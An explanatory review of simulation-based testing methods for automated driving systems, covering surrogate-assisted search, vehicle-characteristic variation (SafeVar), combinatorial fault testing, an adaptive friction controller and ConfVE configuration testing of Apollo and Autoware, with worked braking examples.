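Matinnejad and colleagues first looked for variables they could ignore. They took 20 points spread across the ranges, shifted one variable at a time and recorded how much each objective changed. Four of the eight variables mattered for stability, and three mattered for each of the other two requirements. They then simulated 1,000 points that differed as much as possible in the important variables, and used the results to build a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the points by one variable at a time so that the results within each group become more alike. In one tree for stability, the group with a target position below 0.433 and a fifth tuning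 value above about 0.021 had an average deviation of 1.35%, compared with 0.78% overall.

The search itself covered only the part with the worst average. It used hill climbing, which makes a small random change to the best point so far and moves to the new point if it scores higher. To save time, the search first used a surrogate model, a quick formula fitted to the results of earlier simulations that predicts the result of a new one with a margin of error. For the flap, a third-degree polynomial fitted to 200 points worked best.

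Suppose the largest overshoot so far is 22% and the surrogate's margin is 2 percentage points. If the surrogate predicts 18% for a new candidate, the candidate is unlikely to set a record, so the search skips the simulation. If it predicts 21%, the candidate might set a record, so the search simulates it and uses the result to improve the surrogate. A prediction takes less than 5 milliseconds. The search simulates every candidate before accepting it as a new worst case, so a wrong prediction can make it miss a failure but not report a false one.

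The surrogate's benefit depended on the requirement. Over 30 repetitions, half the runs with a surrogate found an overshoot of at least 23.4%, while the search without one did not get past about 22.3%, even with 5,000 seconds. For responsiveness, both searches reached the same result, but the one with the surrogate was about eight times faster. The surrogate made no difference for stability, the one requirement for which the study found an entirely new kind of failure. Its predictions for stability were off by about 17% on average, compared with less than 3% for the other two requirements, so the search had to simulate almost every candidate anyway.

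The comparison also leaves out preparation time. The 1,000 exploratory simulations take 31 seconds each, or more than eight hours in total, which is about ten times as long as the search that follows.

### A fixed car and a moving pedestrian

*Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) combined surrogate models with NSGA-II to test PeVi. PeVi is a camera system that warns the driver of people or animals ahead when visibility is poor, but it doesn't brake or steer.

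This study varied the scenario without changing the car itself. Its five variables were the car's speed (3.5 to 90 km/h) and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. The car and the pedestrian each kept a constant speed during a run. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues mention that road friction can influence PeVi through the car's speed, and that the size and position of PeVi's warning zones depend on the type of car. But each run in the simulator PreScan took about two minutes, so they kept only the factors that an expert at their partner company considered most essential. PreScan also limited the choice because it could automatically change only the properties of the car and the pedestrian between runs.

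The search minimised three objectives:

- the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian
- the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the most urgent of PeVi's warning zones
- the smallest time to collision

They all measure how demanding a situation is, regardless of whether PeVi detects the pedestrian, so a separate check has to establish whether the warning came in time. In several of the resulting scenarios, PeVi missed the pedestrian or reacted only just before the collision. These cases had been missing from the company's manual tests, and helped its engineers identify the speeds and walking directions at which detection was more likely to fail.

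With several objectives, there is no single best result so far, which makes it harder to decide when to skip a simulation. A neural network predicts every objective for each new candidate, and the margin of error gives an optimistic and a pessimistic value. The algorithm ranks all the candidates together, using the optimistic values for those it has not simulated. If a simulated candidate comes first, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, it simulates the candidate with the best pessimistic values and ranks the candidates again. Once it has filled the ten places in the population, it discards the remaining candidates without simulating them. This reduced the average number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9.

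According to the paper, a generation has about a 97.5% chance of selecting the same candidates as it would without surrogates. This seems too high, because 97.5% is the probability that a single prediction is not worse than the actual value by more than its margin. A generation with ten new candidates and three objectives requires 30 predictions. If their errors were independent, at least one would exceed its margin in about 53% of generations. Many of these errors would not change which candidates survive, but the guarantee is still weaker than stated.

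Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran each method 40 times for 150 minutes. They compared the Pareto fronts mainly by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible objective values a front covers. From 30 minutes onwards, NSGA-II with surrogates did significantly better than random search, and the effect was large. Its advantage over ordinary NSGA-II was not statistically significant, which they attribute to the small number of runs. They point out that the worst run with surrogates was much better than the worst run without them, but this is weak evidence because it compares only one run from each method.

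Preparation matters even more here than it did for the flap. The networks learned from 1,000 simulations, which take about 33 hours at two minutes each. A 150-minute search has time for only about 75, and random search was not given any extra simulations beforehand. The training may be worthwhile for a team that plans to search the same system many times, but a team that needs only one search could instead use those hours to run ordinary NSGA-II for 13 times as long.

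### When a small difference has a large effect

The next step came from research on product lines, which are families of related products made from shared parts, such as one car model with a choice of engines and brakes. A multi-product line combines several such families. In *Towards a framework for the analysis of multi-product lines* (2019), Ali, Arcaini and colleagues applied this idea to the car industry, where it offers a common way to describe different sources of variation.

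Lee, Arcaini and colleagues (2019), in *Stability analysis for safety of automotive multi-product lines*, studied a problem they had noticed while working with an industrial partner. In some situations, slight fluctuations in production parameters, environmental conditions or driving inputs changed safety drastically. They call this instability. (In the flap study, stability meant that the flap settles at its target.) They formulated the search for unstable cases as an optimisation problem with several objectives, and found such cases in an industrial multi-product line.

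Instability is a property of a pair of neighbouring settings, so a simple way to search for it is to make each candidate a pair, then minimise the distance between the two settings and maximise their difference in safety. This invented example shows how that differs from looking for the nearest failure. Two driving systems make the same emergency stop with increasingly heavy cars, and the table gives the remaining gap in metres.

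| Added mass | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 (crash) |
| System B | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A search for the nearest failure finds a crash at 25% for system A and none for system B. A search for instability finds the change in system B between 10% and 15%, where the gap shrinks by 1.9 metres. System A's gap never shrinks by more than 0.6 metres in one step. A jump like system B's could occur if the heavier car reaches a software threshold slightly later, which triggers a different manoeuvre.

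System A is the more urgent problem for someone about to load the car heavily. System B may be worse for a manufacturer, because if normal production differences put cars on both sides of the jump, a successful test of one car is weak evidence that the next would pass. Jumps also make the nearest failure harder to find, because some searches work by following a gradually shrinking gap, and the gap doesn't shrink gradually before a jump.

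The nearest failure is also always measured from the original setting, whereas instability can occur around any setting. Looking for instability therefore suits a product line, which has many equally normal versions and no obvious starting point. However, Lee and colleagues also vary the environment and driving inputs, so not every unstable case in their sense is due to the car.

Whether a change counts as steep depends on the safety measure. In the braking example of the previous section, the remaining gap shrinks gradually, by about 14 centimetres for each 1% of the original brake force lost at first and by 21 centimetres close to the crash limit. Impact speed is zero up to the limit, then rises to 1.6 m/s with the next 1% lost and by only another 0.7 m/s with the 1% after that. A search for steep changes in impact speed would therefore lead to the crash limit, but it would barely distinguish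 one part of the limit from another. A car with 25% less tyre friction would score about as well as one with the much smaller combined change of extra mass and weaker brakes.

Comparing pairs also has practical drawbacks. Each new pair needs two simulations, and if the simulator is not perfectly repeatable, random variation can look like instability. For example, if two runs with identical settings can differ by 20 centimetres, then two runs with cars whose masses differ by 0.1% could appear to show a change of 2 metres per 1% of mass. A tester can avoid this by requiring a minimum difference between the two settings or by repeating each run.

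### From product lines to driver assistance

Onwudiwe's 2020 master's thesis at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, *Assessing Instability caused by Multiple Parameters of Automotive Multi-product Lines*, applied search algorithms to instability that arises from several parameters. In 2021, Yin and colleagues used search to analyse how variations in product configuration affect driver assistance systems. This combined two earlier lines of work, since the flap study had varied product parameters without a driving task and the PeVi study had tested driver assistance without varying the product. Three of the four researchers on the 2021 study, Arcaini, Yue and Ali, later worked with Pan and colleagues on SafeVar, which applies the approach to complete driving systems.

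## SafeVar: the smallest vehicle changes that make two driving systems unsafe

Pan and colleagues released SafeVar as a preprint in November 2023. They argue that existing test methods are promising but use only a fixed set of vehicle settings. SafeVar starts from the original setting and searches for the smallest changes to it that affect safety.

The preprint covers two ADSs and two driving simulators. SafeVar, using NSGA-II as its search algorithm, generated more critical settings than random search or a mutation-based fuzzer, which repeatedly and randomly changes a test input. Pan and colleagues also identified critical vehicle characteristics and reported how much these had to vary to put the cars in unsafe situations.

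Pan, Wang and colleagues published the journal version in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in March 2026, under the title *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of Vehicle Characteristics Variations in Autonomous Driving Systems*. The comparison with random search and the fuzzer comes from the preprint.

### What a higher count shows

Random search ignores the results of earlier runs. If NSGA-II finds more critical settings with the same number of simulations, the safety scores must be guiding it towards them. This isn't guaranteed, because a driving system could respond to vehicle changes so erratically that one run's result wouldn't help in choosing the next.

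How much the win over the fuzzer adds depends on whether the fuzzer uses feedback from earlier runs. *DriveFuzz* (2022), which tests driving systems by altering traffic, weather and puddles, scores the quality of each drive and uses the score to guide further alterations towards worse driving. Beating such a fuzzer would suggest that NSGA-II's way of combining and ranking candidates helps, since both methods learn from earlier runs. Beating a fuzzer without feedback would add little, because such a fuzzer is much closer to random search.

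A count of critical settings also ignores the size of the changes. Suppose the tester in the earlier braking example lets mass, brake force and tyre friction each vary by up to 20%. A trivial program could always set the brake force to its lower limit and choose only normal or greater masses. Every run would end in a crash, so the program would beat NSGA-II on this count, because NSGA-II also tests safe cars. But all of the program's changes would have a Euclidean size of at least 0.2, while the smallest change that causes a crash has a size of 0.133.

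Near-duplicates can inflate the count too. In the braking example, a car with 10% more mass and 10% less brake force is a critical setting, and so is one with 10.1% more mass and the same reduced brake force, but an engineer learns nothing new from the second. *SimADFuzz* (2024), which uses NSGA-II to select traffic scenarios, credits the algorithm's crowding distance with keeping the selection diverse. However, crowding distance compares only the candidates' scores on the objectives. Two cars with the same size of change and the same remaining gap count as neighbours even if one is overloaded and the other has worn brakes. A tester who wants different kinds of failure has to group the critical settings by their physical changes or add diversity as a separate objective.

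### Which characteristics are critical

Whether a characteristic counts as critical depends partly on the bounds of the search. In the braking example, friction has to fall by 25% before the car hits the obstacle. If the search allows changes of up to 20%, changing friction doesn't affect whether the car crashes, even in combination with changes to the other two characteristics. If it allows changes of up to 30%, a loss of friction alone can cause a crash. Two correct studies of the same car and software could therefore disagree about whether friction is critical.

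The scenario matters just as much. Suppose the car swerves around the obstacle at 15 m/s along an arc with a radius of 30 metres, without braking. It then needs a sideways acceleration of

$$\frac{v^2}{R} = \frac{15^2}{30} = 7.5\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

and the tyres can supply 8.83 m/s² in the original setting. The table gives the smallest change in a single characteristic that makes each manoeuvre fail. It also includes a more cautious driving system that approaches the same obstacle at 13 m/s.

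| Manoeuvre | Mass alone | Brake force alone | Friction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop from 15 m/s | +20.9% | −17.3% | −25.0% |
| Emergency stop from 13 m/s | +64.7% | −39.3% | −45.0% |
| Swerve at 15 m/s | no effect | no effect | −15.1% |

With bounds of 20%, mass and brake force are critical in the stop from 15 m/s, and friction is irrelevant. Of these three, only friction is critical in the swerve. Extra mass has no effect there in this simple model because it raises the grip and the force needed in the same proportion. Two scenarios can therefore show that a characteristic is dangerous in some situation, but they are weak evidence that another is harmless.

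*VehDyn* (2026), a dataset of 100,800 five-second clips of simulated drives, gives some idea of what to expect with more realistic cars. In emergency braking, every vehicle model needed more distance as friction fell, and speed had a stronger effect when friction was low. Differences between models under the same conditions were small. Friction is therefore a plausible candidate for a critical characteristic in braking scenarios. The results are weaker evidence about mass, because a heavier production model usually has brakes to match, while a search can add mass without changing the brakes.

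The models in *VehDyn* differed more in how far their bodies tipped forwards or leaned sideways. A camera fixed to the body tips with it, so softer suspension or a higher load could cause trouble by changing the images the software receives, even if the car stops in the same distance.

### How far is too far?

The threshold at which a change in one characteristic becomes dangerous depends on the other characteristics. In the stop from 15 m/s, the car can lose 17.3% of its brake force at normal mass, but only 9.0% with 10% more mass and 0.7% with 20% more. If a manufacturer used an otherwise unchanged car to set the loss of brake force at which workshops replace the pads, the limit would be far too high for a car that often carries a full load.

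Critical settings found by a search also tend to contain changes that play no part in the crash. Suppose the search returns a car with 10% more mass, 10% less brake force and 8% less friction. The tester can restore one characteristic at a time and repeat the run:

| Restored to its original value | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Crash |
| Friction | Crash |
| Mass | Stops with 1.38 m to spare |
| Brake force | Stops with 1.53 m to spare |

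The crash needs both the extra mass and the weaker brakes, but not the loss of friction. Counting how often each characteristic differs from its original value among the critical settings would not reveal this. The check takes one extra simulation per characteristic, which is far less computation than the search. But it can miss some causes. If the brakes and the tyres are each bad enough to cause the crash on their own, restoring only one does not prevent it, so the tester has to restore both together.

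*ROCAS* (2024) uses a more elaborate version of the same idea to explain accidents. It starts with a crash and searches for the smallest change to the driving software's settings that prevents it, so it goes from unsafe to safe rather than the reverse. Most of the thousands of settings have nothing to do with the accident, so it changes several at once to find a relevant one sooner. Changing several at once could also help a study that varied dozens of vehicle characteristics.

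Another way to judge a characteristic is by its average effect over many drives. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) takes this approach in CARLA, examining whether swapping the ego vehicle for another model changes how many infractions the driving system commits. SafeVar addresses a different question, since a change that makes no difference on most drives can still cause a crash in one scenario.

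Another weakness of thresholds is that danger need not increase steadily with the size of the change. When Li and colleagues varied the positions of other vehicles, they found cases in which an autopilot drove safely with a certain amount of room but unsafely with more. They note that such anomalies make systematic testing extremely difficult. Changes to the car itself could have a similar effect. A car with 10% more mass might pull out into a gap slightly too short for it, while one with 15% more might reach the junction a moment later and wait.

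If so, a crash at 10% does not prove that every heavier car will crash, nor does a safe run at 15% prove that the cars in between are safe. A search that reports 15% as the smallest critical change may also have missed a narrow band of dangerous settings closer to the original. NSGA-II can report the smallest critical change only among the settings it simulated, so a tester who wants to use that number as a safety limit should run more tests below it.

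### Comparing the two driving systems

In the table of manoeuvres, the cautious system can lose 39.3% of its brake force before it crashes, more than twice as much as the faster system. It tolerates the larger loss because it drives 2 m/s slower and so starts with more room to spare. It is no better at handling a changed car, since both systems command full braking after the same delay and neither takes the car's condition into account.

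That spare room protects a passenger as well as anything else would, but the distinction matters to a developer. A developer can gain tolerance either by making the car drive more slowly everywhere or by making the software detect that the car responds differently, so that it slows down only when necessary. In the extreme case, a system that never sets off would tolerate any change to the car. *ROCAS* faces the same problem in its search for a remedy, since setting the speed to zero would prevent almost any accident. It therefore also requires the car's path after the change to stay similar to the original one. To compare two driving systems, a tester could report the speed and remaining gap of each original run next to the smallest critical change.

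Using two simulators helps to guard against results that depend on the quirks of one program. But if each driving system runs in only one simulator, a difference between the systems' results could equally come from the simulators' tyre or brake models. Running both systems in both simulators would separate the two explanations. Even then, the simulators could agree with each other and still differ from a real car. Comparisons of vehicle dynamics are also relatively scarce, with the review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counting 37 studies that report them, against 107 for sensors and perception.

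## Combinations of faults and conditions that lead to crashes

Some crashes happen only when several things change together, so an engineer who tests changes to a car one at a time will miss these crashes. Single-change tests are easier to plan than a search over all the changes together, and each result has an obvious cause.

In the earlier braking example, suppose a heavy car has 10% more mass, weak brakes apply 10% less force and worn tyres have 15% less friction. Both plans in this table need four runs.

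| Run | One change at a time | Every pair of values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original car | Original car |
| 2 | Heavy | Weak brakes, worn tyres |
| 3 | Weak brakes | Heavy, worn tyres |
| 4 | Worn tyres | Heavy, weak brakes |

When the tester makes one change at a time, the car always stops before the obstacle. The plan that covers every pair of changes needs no more runs, and its last run ends in a crash. That crash has two possible causes, however, so the tester needs further runs to find out whether one of them alone would have been enough.

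### Combinatorial strength

A set of tests has combinatorial strength $t$ if, for any $t$ parameters, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. Changing one characteristic at a time gives strength 1, and the plan on the right has strength 2. Strength 3 requires testing all eight possible cars, including the heavy one with both weak brakes and worn tyres.

The saving is larger when there are more parameters. Wotawa (2022), in *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions*, gives the example of software that must run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser and three other components. Ten tests cover every pair of component choices. Any four of the ten three-value vehicle characteristics considered earlier have only 81 combinations, compared with 59,049 for all ten. Strength 4 therefore needs at least 81 runs. In practice it needs more, because a set of runs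 can rarely include each combination of every four characteristics exactly once.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied how many parameters software tests need to cover in combination, a number called the strength of the tests. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two parameters trigger most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST (2016) knew of no failure that involved more than six, and noted that each condition may be harmless on its own. NIST explains elsewhere that the number of tests grows roughly with $v^t \log n$, where $t$ is the strength, $n$ is the number of parameters and $v$ is the number of values for each. Adding a parameter therefore requires few extra tests, while each increase in strength multiplies the number of tests.

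Driving researchers use the same idea. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) calls combinatorial testing a cornerstone technique for deriving test scenarios. *WM-Cov* (2026), a measure of how thoroughly a set of simulated drives tests a system, counts pairs of features as well as single ones.

### Every pair of faults in an emergency lane change

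In *Crash-Prone Fault Combination Identification for Over-Actuated Vehicles During Evasive Maneuvers* (2024), Da Silva Junior, Birkner and colleagues at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany applied this kind of testing to a simulated car with failing parts. Each wheel has its own motor, brake and steering actuator. The car comes upon a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead and has to change lanes while braking fully. Stopping from 130 km/h would take more than 66 metres even on a dry road.

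Each of the 12 actuators can fail in two ways:

- Steering turns the wheel twice as far as commanded, or sticks in the straight-ahead position.
- A brake has no effect, or locks its wheel.
- A motor delivers half the commanded torque, or none.

Da Silva Junior and colleagues simulated cars with at most two faults, never both at the same wheel. These rules allow one car without faults, 24 with one fault and 216 with two. They ran all 241 at seven speeds from 75 to 130 km/h and three friction values from 0.3 (ice) to 1.0 (dry), for a total of 5,061 runs. They call the design fractional because combining the faults freely would take more than 11 million runs. Within the two-fault limit, however, they tested every combination of faults, speed and friction value, without a search algorithm or random sampling.

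The car collided in 53.5% of the runs, left the road in 6.9% and completed the lane change in 39.6%. (The abstract gives 53% as the success rate, but the detailed results show that it is the collision rate.) The car succeeded in 75.1% of runs on dry roads, which implies a success rate of only about 22% on the two slippery surfaces combined. Success on dry roads fell from 94.2% at 75 km/h to 58.9% at 130 km/h.

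Crashes on dry roads required at least one fault, but many of those on slippery roads required none. In earlier tests with every actuator working, the same controller had handled 130 km/h on a dry road but only about 80 km/h with less grip.

The researchers separated the effects of these factors using analysis of variance, which tests whether average outcomes differ between groups by more than chance would explain. Only friction and speed had a significant effect on collisions on their own, while none of the 12 actuators did. But 14 pairs of factors had a significant joint effect, and 11 of those pairs included friction or speed. The other three combined a front-left steering fault with a fault in the front-right steering, the front-right brake or the rear-left brake. A front-left steering fault also had a significant effect when combined with higher speed.

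Single faults can still be dangerous. The analysis averages over all speeds and surfaces, so it can miss a fault that causes a crash only at high speed on a dry road, because many icy runs end in a crash anyway. The method also assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve, which fits poorly when the only outcomes are crash or no crash.

The totals don't show how many crashes required two faults. At 130 km/h on a dry road, 99 of the 241 cars failed. Each fault occurs in 18 of the pairs, so if five faults could each cause a failure alone, they could account for up to 95 of the 99. To count the failures that required both faults, a tester would have to discard every pair in which one fault is enough.

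Faults such as a locked wheel are also far more severe than the changes SafeVar looks for. The results therefore support the idea that faults, speed and grip interact, but they do not show how small the changes in a dangerous combination can be.

### Emergency braking and the number four

Klück, Wotawa and colleagues at Graz University of Technology examined the results of searches on two automatic emergency braking systems in *Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing* (2021). They found that at least four parameters had to interact before critical scenarios became highly probable.

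Crashes may depend on several parameters at once because of geometry. A car's high speed alone is a poor predictor of whether it will hit a pedestrian, who may cross long before it arrives. A collision becomes likely only when the speeds and starting positions of the car and the pedestrian bring them to the same place at the same time. If crashes typically depend on four parameters, a test set of strength 2 will include the dangerous combination only by chance.

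*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) then compared the two approaches on two prototype braking systems. The scenarios were based on European New Car Assessment Programme tests and contained up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, with varying speeds and positions. The search used a genetic algorithm to look for scenarios with the shortest time to collision. Each test set had roughly 1,000 scenarios, and the figures for search and random testing are averages over ten sets.

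| Method | Crashes, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Pairs covered | Triples covered | Combinations of four covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 198 | 397 | about 75% | about 30% | about 9% |
| Random tests | 39 | 34 | 80% | 34% | 11% |
| Strength 2 | 36 | 77 | 100% | 42% | 13% |

The search produced by far the most crashes but covered the fewest combinations, even fewer than random testing. It concentrated on scenarios that had already proved dangerous. In system 1, many of these involved a pedestrian stepping out from the right, sometimes from behind parked cars, and much of the search consisted of variations on this scenario.

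Klück and colleagues also sorted the crashes into five types, which were collisions with the vehicle ahead and frontal or side collisions with each of the two pedestrians. Results for the rarer types differed from the totals. In system 2, the strength-2 set produced one frontal collision with the second pedestrian, while the search and random testing produced none in more than 9,000 tests each. In system 1, however, the strength-2 set produced no collision with the vehicle ahead, although two of the ten search sets did. Only a strength-3 set found all five types in both systems.

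That success may be partly due to the size of the strength-3 set, which had 21,418 tests, about 22 times as many as the strength-2 set. But size does not fully explain it. Frontal collisions with the second pedestrian made up 1.3% of the strength-3 tests on system 2. At that rate, the 9,780 random tests should have included about 130 of these collisions, but they included none. The methods must have generated quite different mixtures of scenarios, and this may have mattered as much as the strength itself.

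Klück and colleagues consider it an open question what strength driving systems need. Even strength 3 can require many tests. For an emergency braking model with 39 parameters, Wotawa reports 993 tests at strength 2 and 34,634 at strength 3.

### From traffic scenarios to vehicle characteristics

The number four does not apply to the car's own characteristics. In a fixed scenario, the other road users are already on course for a close encounter with the car, so the search does not have to create one. Vehicle characteristics can also substitute for one another, because several affect the same quantity, such as the car's deceleration.

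The search's limits on how far each characteristic can vary affect how many must change to cause a crash and which ones count as critical. In the braking example, if no characteristic can vary by more than 9%, the car never crashes. With a limit of 15%, a crash requires both extra mass and weaker brakes. With a limit of 20%, weaker brakes alone are enough.

The Graz results give reason to expect that conditions and scenarios interact. Wotawa shows one scenario in which the car crashes on a wet road but not on a dry one. An earlier study by the group varied eight parameters of the vehicles' movements but kept friction at 0.9 throughout, so it could not have found a crash that happens only on a wet road.

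Combinatorial testing also needs some adaptation for vehicle characteristics, because mass and brake force vary continuously instead of having a short list of values. The 2025 survey describes a method that first covers the combinations of intervals and then draws values within them, often according to how frequently they occur in reality. The method guarantees coverage only of the intervals, so it can miss a crash that depends on the exact values. In the braking example, if a tester ran every combination of 9% changes, all the cars would stop, but a car with 10% more mass and 10% less brake force would crash.

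A search like SafeVar's is better suited than a combinatorial test set to finding a small dangerous change, but if it finds nothing, the tester does not know which combinations it skipped. A combinatorial set provides a definite list of the combinations the car has passed. Wotawa suggests using both, with a high-strength set as the final check once the search is no longer getting closer to failures.

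### A controller that estimates its own grip

Testing can reveal dangerous combinations, but the software could also avoid some of them by noticing that the car or the road has changed. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that does this for tyre grip and compares it with three versions of a controller that assumes a fixed friction value.

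All four drove the same 2,411-metre simulated track as fast as they could. After 23 metres of dry road, friction drops to 0.3. Later sections have values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4.

| Friction assumed by the controller | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (dry) | Crash at 200 metres |
| 0.6 (wet) | Crash at 262 metres |
| 0.3 (ice) | Full lap in 202.7 seconds |
| 1.0 at the start, then adapting | Full lap in 153.2 seconds |

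Both crashes happened on the section with a friction of 0.3. They came from the combination of a slippery surface and software set for more grip. Two controllers drove through that section safely, and an assumed friction of 1.0 would have been correct on a dry road.

The adaptive controller relies on a formula for the force that the rear tyres produce:

$$F = C\kappa - \frac{C^2 \kappa \sigma}{3\mu F_z} + \frac{C^3 \kappa \sigma^2}{27(\mu F_z)^2}.$$

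Here $C$ is the stiffness of the tyres, $\kappa$ is the slip (the relative difference between the wheel's speed and the car's), $\sigma$ is the total slip including sideways movement, and $F_z$ is the load on the tyres. Friction $\mu$ appears only in the product $\mu F_z$, the greatest force the tyres can transmit. The controller estimates this product by comparing the car's measured motion with the formula's prediction, so it can adapt to worn tyres or a wet road without having to tell them apart.

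The formula fails once the tyres begin to slide. The controller detects sliding when more slip produces little more force. It then stops learning and lowers its estimate step by step, because a sudden drop could leave the planner with no permitted trajectory. The planner computes a new trajectory 50 times a second, using the latest estimate.

The cautious controller, which used a fixed assumption of 0.3, was just as safe on this track. The car's largest deviation from its intended path was 0.78 metres, compared with 0.77 metres for the adaptive controller. However, the cautious controller's lap was 32% longer because it drove every section as if it were the most slippery one. Its assumption also matched that section exactly, which a real designer could not count on.

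Adapting also has drawbacks. The controller reserves about 1,390 newtons of force at the rear wheels for corrections, which is 11% of what the tyres can transmit under the best conditions in the design range but 87% under the worst. The designers must specify the range of friction in advance, here 0.2 to 1.05.

A more basic difficulty is that the estimate lags behind the actual grip, because the controller can update it only by using the tyres. The proof that the estimate approaches the true value requires driving that keeps varying the tyre forces enough. After gentle cruising, the controller might therefore not detect worn tyres until the car brakes for an obstacle, when too little distance is left for a better estimate to help.

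Zhou and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation, and only for changes in grip. Their design assumes the car's mass is known, and its guarantee on speed control holds only if the car can deliver the force the controller commands. The heavy car with weak brakes in the braking example would still hit the obstacle, however accurately the software estimated tyre grip.

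## Settings inside the driving software: Apollo and Autoware

In the friction experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the car and the track stayed the same, and whether the car crashed depended on a number in the software. Chen and colleagues counted 1,943 options in Apollo's configuration files and 2,475 in Autoware's. In 2024 they published ConfVE (Configuration Violation Emerger), the first automated method for testing a driving system under different settings. It replays recorded driving situations with different software options, without changing the car, to find failures that do not occur with the default values.

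*ROCAS* counts only 1,114 options in Apollo 7.0, so the total apparently depends on what counts as an option. Either number is too large for a search whose runs each take at least 30 seconds. The ConfVE experiments therefore covered only 277 options in Apollo 7.0 and 245 in Autoware 1.0, all from one part of the planning software. Most of these options are decimal numbers, and the rest include whole numbers, on/off switches and text.

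### How the search changes a configuration

A candidate is a list with one value per option, initially the defaults. Each mutation changes one option by drawing a new value for a number, flipping a switch, or deleting, repeating or reordering characters in a text value. Changes accumulate over the generations, but because they are made one at a time, a tester can see which one came just before a failure.

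Crossover cuts two lists at the same random position and swaps everything after the cut. Suppose one parent has an acceleration penalty of 1.0 and a limit of 700 iterations, and the other has 5.0 and 500. If the cut falls between these two options, one child gets 1.0 and 500, and the other gets 5.0 and 700. Unlike the crossover in the braking example, this method never produces a value between those of the parents.

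The search also needs a sensible range of values for each option, but Chen and colleagues found bounds in the code for only 15 of the 197 numeric options in Apollo's planning file. An absurd value often stops a module from starting, and the car then stands still for the whole run, which hides the effect of every other option.

ConfVE narrows the range of values it tries for an option when one of them makes a module fail. If the default is 10 and a value of 5,000 causes a failure, the search never again tries a value above 5,000 for that option. This avoids many wasted runs, but it assumes that the latest change caused the failure. If an earlier change in the same candidate was partly responsible, the search may rule out values that would have worked.

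### Replayed scenarios and four objectives

The Apollo scenarios came from four existing test generators (AV-Fuzzer, AutoFuzz, scenoRITA and DoppelTest), and the Autoware scenarios came from the Autoware Evaluator, a platform run by the Autoware Foundation. ConfVE extracts the route, the movements of the other road users and the traffic lights from each recorded run, and replays them under a new configuration.

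ConfVE tests each configuration in ten scenarios, giving priority to those with rare violations, many different planning decisions and winding routes. When a scenario produces a new failure, ConfVE replaces it, because it would tend to produce similar failures again. The method therefore uses fixed scenarios for each comparison but does not keep searching one scenario for the smallest dangerous change.

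NSGA-II selects the configurations, using four quantities that it tries to make as large as possible:

- the number of new violations
- the number of different types among them
- the number of different planning decisions, such as yielding, overtaking or stopping
- the winding of the route, measured as the distance driven divided by the straight-line distance from start to end

None of these objectives measures how far a configuration is from the default, so a tiny change and an absurd one score the same if they cause the same failures. Like a simple crash count, the objectives also don't count near misses, so the search relies on the assumption that complicated drives are more likely to go wrong.

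The search also ran for only a few generations. The 99 experiments lasted ten hours each and comprised 124,950 runs in total. That is about 1,260 runs per experiment, enough for roughly 126 configurations, or six generations of 20. With more than 240 options and one mutation at a time, many options can hardly have changed at all.

### From a broken rule to a unique violation

ConfVE checks nine rules. Six cover collisions, harsh acceleration, harsh braking, speeding, spending too long on a lane boundary and changing lanes in a junction. The other three cover software modules that respond too late, fail to start, or start but produce no useful output.

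ConfVE counts a collision as evidence of a bug only if the car is moving and hits something in front of it, since the other road user is probably to blame for a collision from the side or behind. This filter removed 196 of 278 collisions. Chen and colleagues treat every violation other than a collision as the system's own fault, because no other road user takes part in it.

Both rules can give the wrong result. Braking counts as harsh above 4 m/s², but the car in the earlier braking example must brake at 6.62 m/s² or more to avoid the obstacle, so a successful emergency stop would count as a bug. A badly configured car that pulls out in front of faster traffic may be hit from behind, and ConfVE would discard that collision.

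A violation must also be new. The same configuration can produce slightly different drives, so ConfVE first runs each scenario ten times with the default settings and collects every violation. A violation under a changed configuration counts as new if its type never occurred in those runs or if it clearly differs from the earlier cases. To check for a difference, ConfVE uses the clustering algorithm DBSCAN to group violations by features such as the car's position, speed and heading, and a violation that ends up in a group of its own is new. For two violations to count as the same, the failing module or the junction must also match, so failures in two different modules are always separate violations.

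ConfVE then compares the new violations with one another in the same way. In one example, two collisions took place 5.3 metres apart with the vehicles pointing in nearly the same directions, so ConfVE counted them as duplicates. It counted a third collision, 181 metres away, as a separate violation.

This procedure reduced 7,045 new violations to 1,818 unique ones, so the 74.19% in the paper's abstract is the share it removed. One bug can still produce several unique violations. Position is one of the features, so a single bad value that stops the planning module can count several times if the car starts from several places. The total also combines results from separate experiments on different maps and scenario sources.

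### What the search found

Chen and colleagues compared ConfVE with two other ways of choosing option values, giving each method ten hours per experiment. Pairwise testing is meant to cover every pair of values, and ConfVD generates wrong values suited to each type of option. The figures are averages of three repetitions, summed over all maps and both driving systems.

| Unique violations | ConfVE | Pairwise testing | ConfVD |
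|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Harsh acceleration or braking | 419 | 248 | 230 |
| Speeding | 223 | 133 | 113 |
| Lane-change violations | 505 | 314 | 263 |
| Module failures | 652 | 719 | 478 |
| Total | 1,818 | 1,427 | 1,096 |

ConfVE found 27% more violations than pairwise testing overall, and 65% more when module failures are excluded. Pairwise testing spent much of its time on configurations that stopped the software from working. ConfVE's learned limits are meant to avoid such configurations.

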